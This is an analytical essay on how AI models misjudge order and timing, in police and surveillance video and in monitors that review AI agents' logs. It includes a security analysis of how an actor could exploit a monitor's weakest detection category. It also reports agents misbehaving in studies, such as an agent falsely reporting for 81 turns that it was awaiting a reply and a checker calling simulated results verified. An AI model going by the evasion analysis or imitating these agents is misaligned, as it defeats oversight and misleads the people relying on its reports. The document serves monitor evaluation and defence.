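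Models did much worse on shoplifting than on explosions, arson, arrests and fights, which tend to involve flames, uniforms or a commotion. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to shoplifting taking up little space and time in the video. Shoplifting is also partly an omission, since an honest customer and a thief may both put an item in a bag and walk out, but the thief doesn't pay. A model that sampled only a few frames from a long video might have no frame showing the item going into the bag, let alone evidence that nobody paid.

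The models also tended to describe abnormal events as normal, such as calling a fight a conversation. They made the opposite mistake less often. Gemini similarly tended to answer "normal", but these models had to write a description, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no alarms.

### Police body cameras

Rapid movement adds to the difficulty of reviewing body camera footage. Princeton Engineering describes a test of 12 models on 185 hours of publicly available recordings from police in three US states and Washington, D.C. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

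On one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right about 77% of the time, and the least accurate were right 11% of the time. The widely quoted error rate of one in four therefore applies to the best models. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and the researchers didn't test any of the specialised products that police departments buy.

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the study behind these figures, singles out "Weapon Out" as an action that even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggles to identify. Princeton Engineering lists handcuffing among the basic facts that models get wrong. Both are errors about content (whether something happened) rather than order (what happened first). The strongest models did well on content in the laboratory tests, which might have suggested they would do better here.

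Officers draw their guns in few encounters, so a model that never reported a gun would still be right about most clips. Chung argues that even 95% accuracy would be too low for this use, but it could be very helpful if someone watches every clip the model selects. It would be far too low for a system that writes records nobody checks.

### Poor pictures or poor timing

Olga Russakovsky, who led the Princeton research, blames the errors on training with staged, well-lit video. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that models trained on clear video perform poorly on low-quality surveillance footage. If so, clearer video or more suitable training might fix errors that seem to come from difficulty recognizing events. The results of Yao and colleagues are weak evidence that resolution isn't the whole explanation. The best hit rate was lower on CHAD than on ShanghaiTech even though CHAD has sharper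 video, but the two collections also contain different anomalies.

TimeCatch kept picture quality constant by swapping frames without changing any of them. A similar test on police footage would use clips in which people can clearly make out two actions, and ask the model what the actions were and which came first. If it named both actions correctly but reversed them, poor picture quality would be an unlikely cause. Neither surveillance study makes this comparison, and an overall accuracy of 77% on police footage doesn't show whether the errors came from poor picture quality or from trouble with order. It's too early to say that the gap between recognizing content and recognizing order is as large in real footage as in the laboratory.

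### What errors cost the people filmed

When police search stored footage, a false match does little harm if someone watches the clip, but a miss may go unnoticed. In *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), a model describes every 30-second window of body-camera footage and stores the description in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, the system retrieves likely windows, and the model must review them again before citing them. This review can correct a false match, but if a description omitted the relevant event, the search may never retrieve that window for review.

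A clip that a search misses might have been evidence for a complaint by the person filmed. Most departments delete recordings after 90 days unless they are part of an investigation, according to Princeton Engineering. A search can also miss a clip because the database has events in the wrong order. If it lists a warning before an officer's use of force, when the warning actually came afterwards, a search for force without prior warning won't find that encounter.

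An imperfect search can still be much better than none. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes a search of New York police recordings based on what people said. Reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops identified in manual audits while watching a quarter of the usual footage, compared with about a quarter of the stops if they chose that footage at random. The search would still miss up to half of the stops, and the people involved would still have no record of what happened.

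Live alarms leave less time to correct a mistake. In Trenton, New Jersey, AI-powered cameras already track pedestrians and drivers, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). If a live monitor misses someone who has collapsed, help may come late, while a false alarm can send police to confront someone who has done nothing wrong. The order of events also matters. Suppose a man grabs a woman and she shoves him away. A monitor that reviews three-second clips separately might get a clip that shows only the shove and report her as the attacker.

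### A summary that reverses who acted first

Written summaries are the hardest case, because a wrong sequence can become part of the official record. Suppose an officer pushes a man and the man pushes back. Here are two possible summaries:

- The officer pushed the man, who then pushed the officer.
- The man pushed the officer, who then pushed the man.

Suppose two versions of an encounter contain the same people and the same two pushes, but the officer pushes first in one and the man pushes first in the other. A check of content alone would accept either. The second version makes the man the aggressor, which could lead to an assault charge against him and clear the officer of using force first. A model that has learned to associate police force with prior resistance might rate the second version as more likely. Nobody seems to have tested this on matched pairs of police footage.

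Many report-writing tools don't receive the video. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) notes that the AI tools studied so far in police body-camera work use only the audio. If two people push each other and nobody describes it aloud, such a tool has no evidence of who pushed first. What people say can also be wrong. Blackstonian's *The problem with police body cameras* recounts the police shooting of Harith Augustus in Chicago in 2018. The body-camera video doesn't show him threatening the officers, but in the audio an officer says "Shots fired at the police." The account that followed called Augustus the offender, and dashboard footage released 13 months later cast doubt on whether he had ever drawn a gun. People wrote that account, but a tool using only the audio would have received the same misleading statement.

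Mustafa and Husain tested four systems that use both video and audio on 27 British recordings totalling 118 minutes. The best system overall combined several models, including GPT-5. The recordings didn't support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Attributing a threat to the wrong person can change who seems to have started a fight, even if every event is in the right order. The recordings are mostly of serious incidents published by news outlets, so the error rates may differ for routine encounters.

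A system could get full marks even on this test while reporting events in reverse order. An event counts as correct if its label is right and the overlap between the reported and true times is at least 30% of the total time they span. Suppose officers restrain someone from 0 to 10 seconds and use a Taser from 10 to 20 seconds. If a system reports the Taser from 4.8 to 14.8 seconds and the restraint from 5.2 to 15.2, each overlap is about 32%, so both events count as correct even though the report puts the Taser first. A test of summaries would need to score the order separately.

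Asking officers to check the drafts may not solve the problem. In *AI is writing police reports*, Fradella and White (2026) report that studies found no time saved, and that AI could introduce errors even when officers reviewed the text. A draft might also influence the officer's memory. Anderson (2025) describes critics' similar fear that watching footage before writing a report may change how officers describe the sequence of their actions. In the example of the two pushes, the officer who pushed first could be the one checking the summary.

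## AI review of software agents' logs

A log avoids many of the problems that make footage hard to review. It lists events one after another, usually with the time of each, so a monitor doesn't have to work out from a few stills which of two actions came first. The payment log, for example, gives the times of both the transfer and the approval.

However, some designers withhold tools' replies from the monitor, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, and logs can also be faulty. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines security logs used to test intrusion detectors. In one set, about 7% of timestamps ran backwards, and there were gaps of up to 8.5 days. A monitor reading such a log may not be able to tell whether the computer was idle or the logging had failed. Most agents' logs do contain the order of events, though, so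 a monitor's performance depends on how well it uses that order.

### Nine monitors and a 20-line program

Xu ran a simple test of this in September 2026, using the assistant that may give one customer another customer's details. The monitor must approve or block each reply. In the easiest version, the leaked detail is plainly the wrong kind, such as the blood type given as a delivery address.

Nine language models averaged a balanced accuracy of 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checks whether the value suits the field scored 100%. Several of the models gave nearly the same verdict whatever they read. The more capable models did not do clearly better than the rest, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The nine included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so current models may do better.

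Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested with and without it, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the models not having been told what to check, since with the instruction they could usually detect a misplaced blood type. They still scored 16 points below the program, and Xu does not explain the remaining gap.

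This fault is a wrong item, so the result isn't direct evidence about whether monitors notice changes in order or timing. A harder version tests whether the monitor notices disagreement between runs. The leaked address looks like any other, so the monitor needs something to compare it with, such as a second run of the same request after another customer's data has changed. If the answer changes too, it must have depended on that customer's data.

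| What the monitor had | Without a rule for comparing | With a rule for comparing |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value on file | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Models given the correct value but not told to compare did only moderately well, and one scored 49%. The last row covers six models and the others seven or more, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.

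One run couldn't settle the question, but when Xu let these monitors answer that they could not verify the reply, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless replies. The closed models of late 2026 were much better at withholding an answer when asked about the order of video frames, though their instructions explained when to do it.

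### Wrong order

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested order in text more directly in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. They generated logs of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether one event occurred and another followed at any later point. Half of the logs satisfied this rule. The payment rule has the same form, since a good session contains an approval and a later transfer. Because the observations are random, a model can't answer by assuming that events followed their usual order, as GPT-4o seemed to do with the instructional videos.

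The gap between the two events ranged from one step to 1,000. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. The strongest models remained accurate at every gap. Small models are therefore weak at judging order in text as well as in video, but the best models can apply a simple rule about order across a very long log.

The models did worse with a complicated rule that nested several conditions about the order of events. Under that rule, the strongest models lost accuracy as the gap grew, as they had to check more rules at once (up to 20), and as each step described more objects. Smaller models struggled with all three even under the simple rule. Checking logs against a company's real policies may well resemble the complicated case, with many rules, exceptions and irrelevant log entries.

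A log breaks the simple rule if either event is missing or if the two are out of order, so the rule doesn't test order alone. Matched pairs of logs that differ only in order would be a cleaner test.

Alamdari and colleagues also tested models on less artificial logs, from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or measured temperatures in simulations. The models had to find every violation of rules such as "this package must arrive before that one". They often missed violations and flagged behaviour that followed the rules. Giving them a correct list of the relevant facts at each step didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had more trouble applying the rule across steps than recognising the events. A small model that only labelled the events, combined with a program that checked their order, did better than the largest models working alone.

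Describing the rule in different ways didn't reliably help either. In Xu's study, one instruction raised the average by 25 points, but those monitors began without knowing what to look for. These models already had the rule and had trouble applying it. If a monitor misses a wrong order, its operator should therefore check whether its instructions include the rule, but including it may not be enough.

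### Missing steps

A run can be unsafe even if every action in it is permitted. An agent might use a secret key legitimately and then fail to delete its copy. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) calls a required safety step that the agent hasn't taken an "unfulfilled obligation". In one real run from the study, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. It stopped after its tests passed, but it hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely.

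Such omissions seem to be common. In programming tasks where its code worked, the model GLM-5.3 left an obligation unfulfilled in 56.9% of runs and took a forbidden action in 30.0%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels, and the tasks came from a test that looks for security flaws, so the rates may not apply to other work.

To test whether monitors notice missing steps, Feng, Zhang and colleagues collected 120 runs with at least one missing step and 120 runs of the same tasks with none. They asked 14 existing models to list the missing steps, and trained their own model, ObligationGuard. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from their figures for flagging and passing runs.

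| Model | Incomplete runs flagged | Complete runs passed | Balanced accuracy | Missing steps correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 80.0% | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.3% | 95.8% | 79.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 73.3% | 69.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 29.2% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
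| ObligationGuard | 85.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 57.5% |

The best existing models named fewer than half of the missing steps but were fairly good at identifying which runs were incomplete. Some of their correct flags were lucky, because flagging an incomplete run counts as correct even if the model names the wrong step, and about a quarter of the steps that Claude Opus 4.8 listed were wrong. A monitor that picks out the right runs could still be useful to a human reviewer. But a system that automatically tells the agent what to finish needs the full list, and no existing model listed exactly the right steps for more than 10% of the incomplete runs.

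Developers trained Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard specifically to catch unsafe content, but both did worse than most of the general-purpose models. Feng, Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training that concentrates on forbidden actions. Their results support that explanation. Training Qwen3-8B on 40,000 artificial examples of missing steps, which produced ObligationGuard, raised the share of missing steps it named from 15.3% to 57.5%.

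The two runs of each task aren't matched pairs, because the agent redid the whole task and other things may have changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also drafted the lists of missing steps and judged the models' answers. Two experienced engineers corrected the lists, but before discussion they agreed on the full list for only 82.2% of the runs. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion about what safety required.

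Models also named a smaller share of missing steps when the need for one had arisen long before the end of the run. Five of the stronger models named an average of 42.8% when no more than four actions followed, and 25.5% when more than 16 did. This drop may partly reflect the number of missing steps. Distance was measured from the earliest obligation in each run, and a run with many obligations is likely to have an early one. The same models did worse when more steps were missing, naming 58.3% when there was one and 23.6% when there were five.

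Monitors do much better if someone has written down the required steps. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated support desk with a fixed procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund or escalate the case, and reply. A program inserted faults into correct runs, one at a time. A 14-billion-parameter model, given the procedure and told to check each step, caught all 50 refunds issued without the eligibility check and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. This model was much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, but it only had to compare six steps with a list, whereas the models in the programming test had to work out the required steps themselves.

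Mohammadi also tested the model with only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so it wasn't detecting those faults. An 8-billion-parameter model given the full log caught 99% of the faults, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

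Even the perfect result on skipped checks calls for some caution, because a monitor that raises no false alarms in 100 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of the alarms would be genuine. The inserted faults may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model do the support work, 13 of its 60 runs ended too early. The monitor caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops the program inserted.

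### Elapsed time and repetition

Timestamps should let a model calculate elapsed time by subtraction. If an agent receives administrator access at 09:50 and gives it up at 15:55, it held that access for just over six hours, however many lines separate the two entries. Neither Alamdari and colleagues nor Mohammadi tests whether models do this. The gaps of up to 1,000 are counted in steps, which might take a minute or a month, and the rules ignore duration. A rule that an invoice must "eventually" be paid is satisfied whether the payment comes at once or a year later.

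A model that can handle a 1,000-step gap may still miss that access lasted six hours instead of ten minutes. A fair test would change only the timestamps, keeping the events and the number of steps the same. It should also include some harmless long durations.

Repetition has received more attention, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing is often stuck. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to use repetition and similar signs to predict when an agent using websites would fail. In one run, the agent had to set a date in January 2030. It clicked "Previous Month" twice instead of choosing the year, then cycled through the same three buttons for fourteen steps. Each click was permissible on a calendar, so a monitor judging clicks one at a time would probably not flag any of them.

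Their monitor uses logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, rather than a language model. It computes a risk score from 31 simple features of the run so far, such as how often the agent has repeated an action, looped or caused an error. Some versions also query the agent several times at each step to see whether its answers agree. The table gives the best version's results on two collections of web tasks. A failure counts as caught only if the monitor stops the run after the critical mistake and before the run ends by itself.

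| Good runs wrongly stopped, at most | Failures caught, WebArena-Lite | Failures caught, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| 20% | 44.3% | 44.5% |

At the loosest setting, the monitor would wrongly flag up to one in five good runs and still miss more than half of the failures. That is too many false alarms to let it stop runs by itself, though it might be acceptable for choosing which runs to review more closely. The method takes little compute when it uses only the features of the log, and this version did about as well as those that also query the agent.

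Pan and colleagues argue that training labels matter a great deal. When they labelled every step of a failed run as bad, the monitor stopped 87% to 93% of good runs at a risk threshold of 0.5. Labelling only the steps from the critical mistake onwards cut this to about 28%. This makes sense, because the early steps of a failed run often look just like those of a successful one. But the second method also labels fewer steps as bad, which generally lowers risk scores. Some of the improvement at a fixed threshold may come from raising the alarm less readily rather than from better sensitivity.

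### Contradictions between distant steps

An early mistake can affect everything an agent does afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Each report looks reasonable on its own, so a monitor could recognise the problem only by comparing the reports with the much earlier entry showing who received the message.

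In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by teams of AI agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. They report that *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by programming agents. A monitor that keeps only the most recent steps could therefore see the failure but miss the error that caused it.

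In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent responsible for checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the agents' response never fully removed the error. They typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

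A separate monitor might do better than the agents doing the work because it has no other task to complete. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent AI judge reading the evidence the agents left unused could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs. But they didn't test one, and every run in their analysis had failed. Successful runs may also contain statements that seem to contradict each other, and a judge that flagged all of them could raise many false alarms.

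The labels are also less certain than the exact figures suggest. Anthropic's Claude read the runs and filled in the records, and Wang and colleagues didn't have people check a sample. They did compare Claude's choices with existing human labels made for a slightly different question, which mistake was decisive. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11.

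A text search that didn't depend on Claude's labels found another kind of contradiction. In 25 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed one of the other agents for 21 of these 25 failures. A reviewer looking for the agent that got the final answer wrong can easily miss that no agent wrote it.

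Monitors can miss contradictions even in a short log. One fault in Mohammadi's tests adds an invented promise to the agent's final reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The monitor that caught every skipped check flagged only 18% of these replies. It caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 attempts. In most of the misses, it discussed the reply and accepted it anyway. The run was only about six steps long, so the distance between the reply and the earlier steps can't explain the misses. The monitor was told to check the agent's steps against a procedure, and it probably needs a separate instruction to compare each claim in the reply with the record.

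Longer logs affect some monitors far more than others. Xu repeated the comparison of two runs with sessions of 2 to 64 turns. With the comparison rule, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points as the sessions grew, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average score declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. Scores on short sessions didn't predict which models would fail on long ones, so an operator has to test a monitor on logs as long as those it will review.

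### Tests that a monitor can pass without using order

Researchers were building programs to find faults in computer logs long before language models could read them. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, note that newer detectors increasingly look for changes in the sequence of events. The usual datasets test that ability poorly. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) compares which information in a log helps a detector and concludes that most of the anomalies in these datasets may have nothing to do with sequence. The presence or content of a particular message usually reveals them.

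Part of the reason is that most public datasets label individual lines as normal or anomalous, so each fault belongs to one line, much as a frame-level anomaly belongs to one frame. A transfer that comes before its approval would be hard to label this way, because neither line is wrong by itself. The main exception is HDFS, a set of logs from a system for storing files across many computers, which has one label per session.

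Even in HDFS, finding faulty sessions depends little on message order. According to *ContraLog* (2026), a method that counts each type of message and ignores order can find many of them, because they lack an important message or contain too many of one type. Removing a message from a session also raised ContraLog's anomaly score more than moving one did. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that most HDFS sessions repeat one of a few patterns of message counts. If a tester splits the sessions at random, many of the patterns in the test set will therefore also be in the training set.

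Researchers still use these datasets to test language models. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses HDFS and two sets of supercomputer logs, BGL and Thunderbird. It trains on earlier entries and tests on later ones, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from information it wouldn't have in practice. But this split doesn't add ordering faults to datasets that contain few of them, so a monitor could do very well on all three and still fail to flag session B.

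A new test can have hidden flaws too. For an earlier version of the leak experiment, Xu wrote the pairs of correct and leaked values by hand, intending that nobody could tell which was which from a single session. Two leading language models reviewed and approved all 40 types of detail. Xu then found that the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way.

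If the values had no bias, each pair would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 3, in either direction, is

2 × (3,276 + 378 + 28 + 1) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000027.

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 25, 26, 27 and 28 heads in 28 tosses. This calculation, known as a sign test, revealed a bias that two AI reviewers had missed. A monitor could have beaten guessing by blocking the larger values, without considering whose data they were. When Xu removed the bias, several findings no longer held. For instance, models that had the correct value on file had seemed to reach 90% without a comparison rule, but the true figure was 68.2%. A sign test would be just as easy to run on a test of order. If the bad logs are usually longer, for example, a monitor could score well by judging length.

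### What developers publish about their monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI use monitors to review the work of AI agents inside their own companies after the agents have acted, and people examine what the monitors flag. Both companies test their monitors on artificial records of an agent doing something harmful. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* assesses what the two companies disclose about these monitors. According to the paper, no other company is known to have published anything on the subject.

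Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard cases that the first monitor flagged. If the monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters kept 60% of those, reviewers would receive only 54%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently. GovAI rightly objects that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

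GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' work they monitor, the share of artificial attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks that the artificial attacks resemble real ones. These measures would help, but they don't include separate scores for wrong order, missing steps or elapsed time, and GovAI mentions no such breakdown in what companies already publish. Without those scores, outsiders can't judge whether a company's monitor would notice a permitted action taken too early or a required action that was skipped.

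## Whether uneven perception makes a monitor insecure

A monitor that catches four kinds of error and misses a fifth may protect one company well and another badly. The argument that this unevenness is a security weakness has four premises:

1. The monitor detects some kinds of change much less often than others, and the pattern lasts long enough to matter.
2. A change of a weakly detected kind can do serious harm by itself.
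3. Whoever the monitor watches can find the weak kind, or training can steer an AI towards it.
4. No other safeguard covers the weak kind.

If all four hold for a particular system, the monitor's average detection rate can greatly overstate how well it protects that system. If any one is false, the argument fails.

### The same average, different protection

Suppose two monitors review the same five kinds of change and raise equally many false alarms. The uneven monitor flags 95% of bad cases for two kinds, 90% for two others and 30% for the last. The even monitor flags 80% for every kind. Both average 80%, but the number of cases they miss depends on which kinds occur:

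| 1,000 bad cases | Missed by the uneven monitor | Missed by the even monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of each kind | 200 | 200 |
| 50 of the weakest kind, the rest spread over the other four | about 106 | 200 |
| All of the weakest kind | 700 | 200 |

The uneven monitor is better if the kind of change it detects worst makes up less than a fifth of the bad cases, which could easily be true of accidents. If someone always chooses that kind, the uneven monitor misses 70% of cases, compared with 20% for the even monitor.

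Researchers who build classifiers have the same problem with rare groups in their data. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) explains that a classifier can have high average accuracy while doing badly on a small group, so it also reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) note in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that minimising a model's average error doesn't guarantee a low error for every group. Worst-group accuracy is still commonly used, for example in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026). The same measure applied to hit rates gives the uneven monitor 30% and the even one 80%.

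Luck can distort a lowest score, however. If a tester gives the even monitor 33 bad cases of each of the five kinds, its lowest score will average about 72%, although its true rate is 80% for every kind. With ten kinds, the average would be about 69%. The lowest score also depends on how the tester groups the cases. A monitor might catch 80% of wrong durations overall but hardly any of the short overruns. Duchi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training a model to do well on every subgroup above a chosen size, without anyone having to name them.

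Whether a monitor's average or lowest score matters more depends on where the faults come from. Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, contrasts programs that must withstand random faults with programs that must withstand an intelligent adversary, who will look for the worst possible failure. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes how hard the second task is, using the example of procedures by which computers identify users over a network. Some of these procedures involve only two to five messages, yet people have found errors in well-known ones years after publication.

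The difference also affects how to spend money on improvements. Suppose that for the same price a developer could raise the uneven monitor's weakest score from 30% to 50%, or raise each of the other four scores by five points. Either would lift the average to 84%, but only the first would help against someone who chooses the kind of change the monitor detects least often. *Nature plays with dice*, a study of how to protect sites from attack, similarly concludes that it is best to concentrate resources where they have the greatest effect when guarding against chance, but to strengthen the most vulnerable sites when guarding against an opponent.

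An operator who judges a monitor's security by estimating how often each kind of fault will occur may be misled if an opponent can research the options before choosing, as Brown and Cox (2011) warn in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. A fault's past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency once someone has a reason to pick it.

### What five attempts change

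Repetition often helps the monitor. Suppose someone breaks a rule five times, always through the kind of change that the uneven monitor catches only 30% of the time, and the monitor's misses are independent. The uneven monitor misses all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it flags at least one about 83% of the time. The even monitor misses all five only 0.03% of the time. A 30% hit rate is therefore fairly good protection against slow, repeated fraud, provided that one alarm is enough to stop it.

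If a single miss is enough to do the harm, repetition helps the wrongdoer instead. At least one of five attempts gets through 99.8% of the time with the uneven monitor and 67% of the time with the even one. If the first alarm ends the attempts, the average number that succeed before it is the miss rate divided by the hit rate, which is 2.3 for the uneven monitor and 0.25 for the even one.

All of these figures assume independence, which is doubtful for a monitor with a systematic blind spot. A hit rate of 30% might mean that every bad case has a 30% chance of detection. It might also mean that the monitor always catches certain cases and never catches the rest. Here are three ways to miss 70% of cases when someone repeats the same violation:

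| Why the monitor misses 70% | Chance that it misses all five | After one miss, chance that it misses the next |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a separate 70% chance | 17% | 70% |
| It always misses half of the cases and has a 40% chance of missing the others each time | 51% | 83% |
| It always misses the same 70% of cases | 70% | 100% |

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that language models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times. Larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, but they make consistent errors about as often or more often. This is a reason to take the lower rows seriously. The checklist monitor for the payment log is an extreme case, since it would never detect a wrong order even if it read each log five times.

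A tester can tell the rows apart by giving a monitor each bad case several times and recording whether it misses the same ones each time. An operator who finds one miss in a live system should also check similar past cases, because the monitor may have missed all of them.

### Deterrence when someone can choose

Economists and mathematicians study such choices with inspection games. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys a rule it has some reason to break. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of weapons inspections.

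In a simple version, an inspectee who obeys gets 0, one who breaks the rule undetected gains *d*, and one who gets caught loses *b*. If the inspector misses a violation with probability *β*, breaking the rule brings an average of

*dβ* − *b*(1 − *β*).

This is negative, so a rational inspectee obeys, when

*β* < 1 / (1 + *d*/*b*).

If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector can miss up to half of all violations and still deter them. The even monitor misses 20%, so it deters every kind. The uneven monitor deters four kinds but not the fifth, because it misses 70% of those violations. Deterring the fifth kind as well would take a penalty of more than 2.3 times the gain, while a quarter of the gain is enough with the even monitor. Unevenness therefore affects whether someone breaks the rule only when the penalty is between 0.25 and 2.3 times the gain. A larger penalty lets both monitors deter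 every kind of violation. If the penalty is smaller, neither deters someone who is free to choose the kind.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make obeying less attractive. In Avenhaus's model, if each false alarm does harm *f* to an honest person and false alarms occur at rate *α*, the limit on misses falls to (*b* − *fα*) / (*b* + *d*). This effect can be small. If the penalty equals the gain, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the harm is half the penalty, the limit falls from 50% to about 49%.

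Violators may also gain more from some kinds of violation than from others. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should work hardest where violators gain most, and that violations will concentrate there too. A kind that is hard to detect may need no extra attention if violators gain little from it.

Inspectors usually have to be unpredictable. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no fixed choice is stable in a standard inspection game. If the inspector always checks, the inspectee obeys and the checks seem wasteful, but if the inspector never checks, the inspectee has no reason to obey. The solution is to check at random, often enough that the inspectee can't expect to gain by breaking the rule.

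Avenhaus applies this to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. In 1997, the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, although inspections were roughly as frequent as the formula recommends. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A monitor with a blind spot has a similar problem, like an inspector who boards trains at random times but never checks the last carriage.

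This also affects whether to keep a monitor's detection rates secret. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a suitable random schedule deters violations for as long as inspections remain. Disclosing good random checks can therefore help, but there is no such benefit to disclosing a fixed blind spot, which secrecy protects only until someone finds it.

### How long a weak spot lasts

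The best objection to the first premise is that companies replace their models often and each version differs. The tests of video models support this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had different weak spots despite almost equal total scores, and ByteDance's models improved greatly at timing within a year. Someone who learned which changes a monitor misses might find that knowledge useless several months later.

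If a monitor's weaknesses change between versions, that is good protection against a plan that takes a year, but not against harm that takes an afternoon, because a weakness only has to last until someone uses it. When Hradil and Sánchez Villegas reworded their questions and lengthened their sequences, they found that weaknesses can be quite stable within one version.

Replacing the model may also leave the weakness in place. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Neither paper measures how well monitors detect changes in order or timing, so it's uncertain whether a new monitor would miss the same changes as the old one.

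The premise seems true of many current monitors, but operators have to check it for each new version.

### Harm that leaves no trace in content

Most harm also changes the content of a recording. A thief has to send the money somewhere, and the unfamiliar account number appears in the log. Suppose 80% of harmful acts in the weakest kind leave such a trace, and the uneven monitor detects 95% of the traces. If detection of the trace is independent of detection of the act, its miss rate is

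0.7 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

The even monitor, which detects 80% of the traces, would miss about 7%. The traces reduce the gap between the two monitors' miss rates from 50 percentage points to 10. This is the strongest reason to think that an uneven monitor will do well in practice. But the calculation assumes that acts leave traces at random. The uneven monitor still misses 70% of the acts that leave no trace, and someone who can choose how to act may prefer those.

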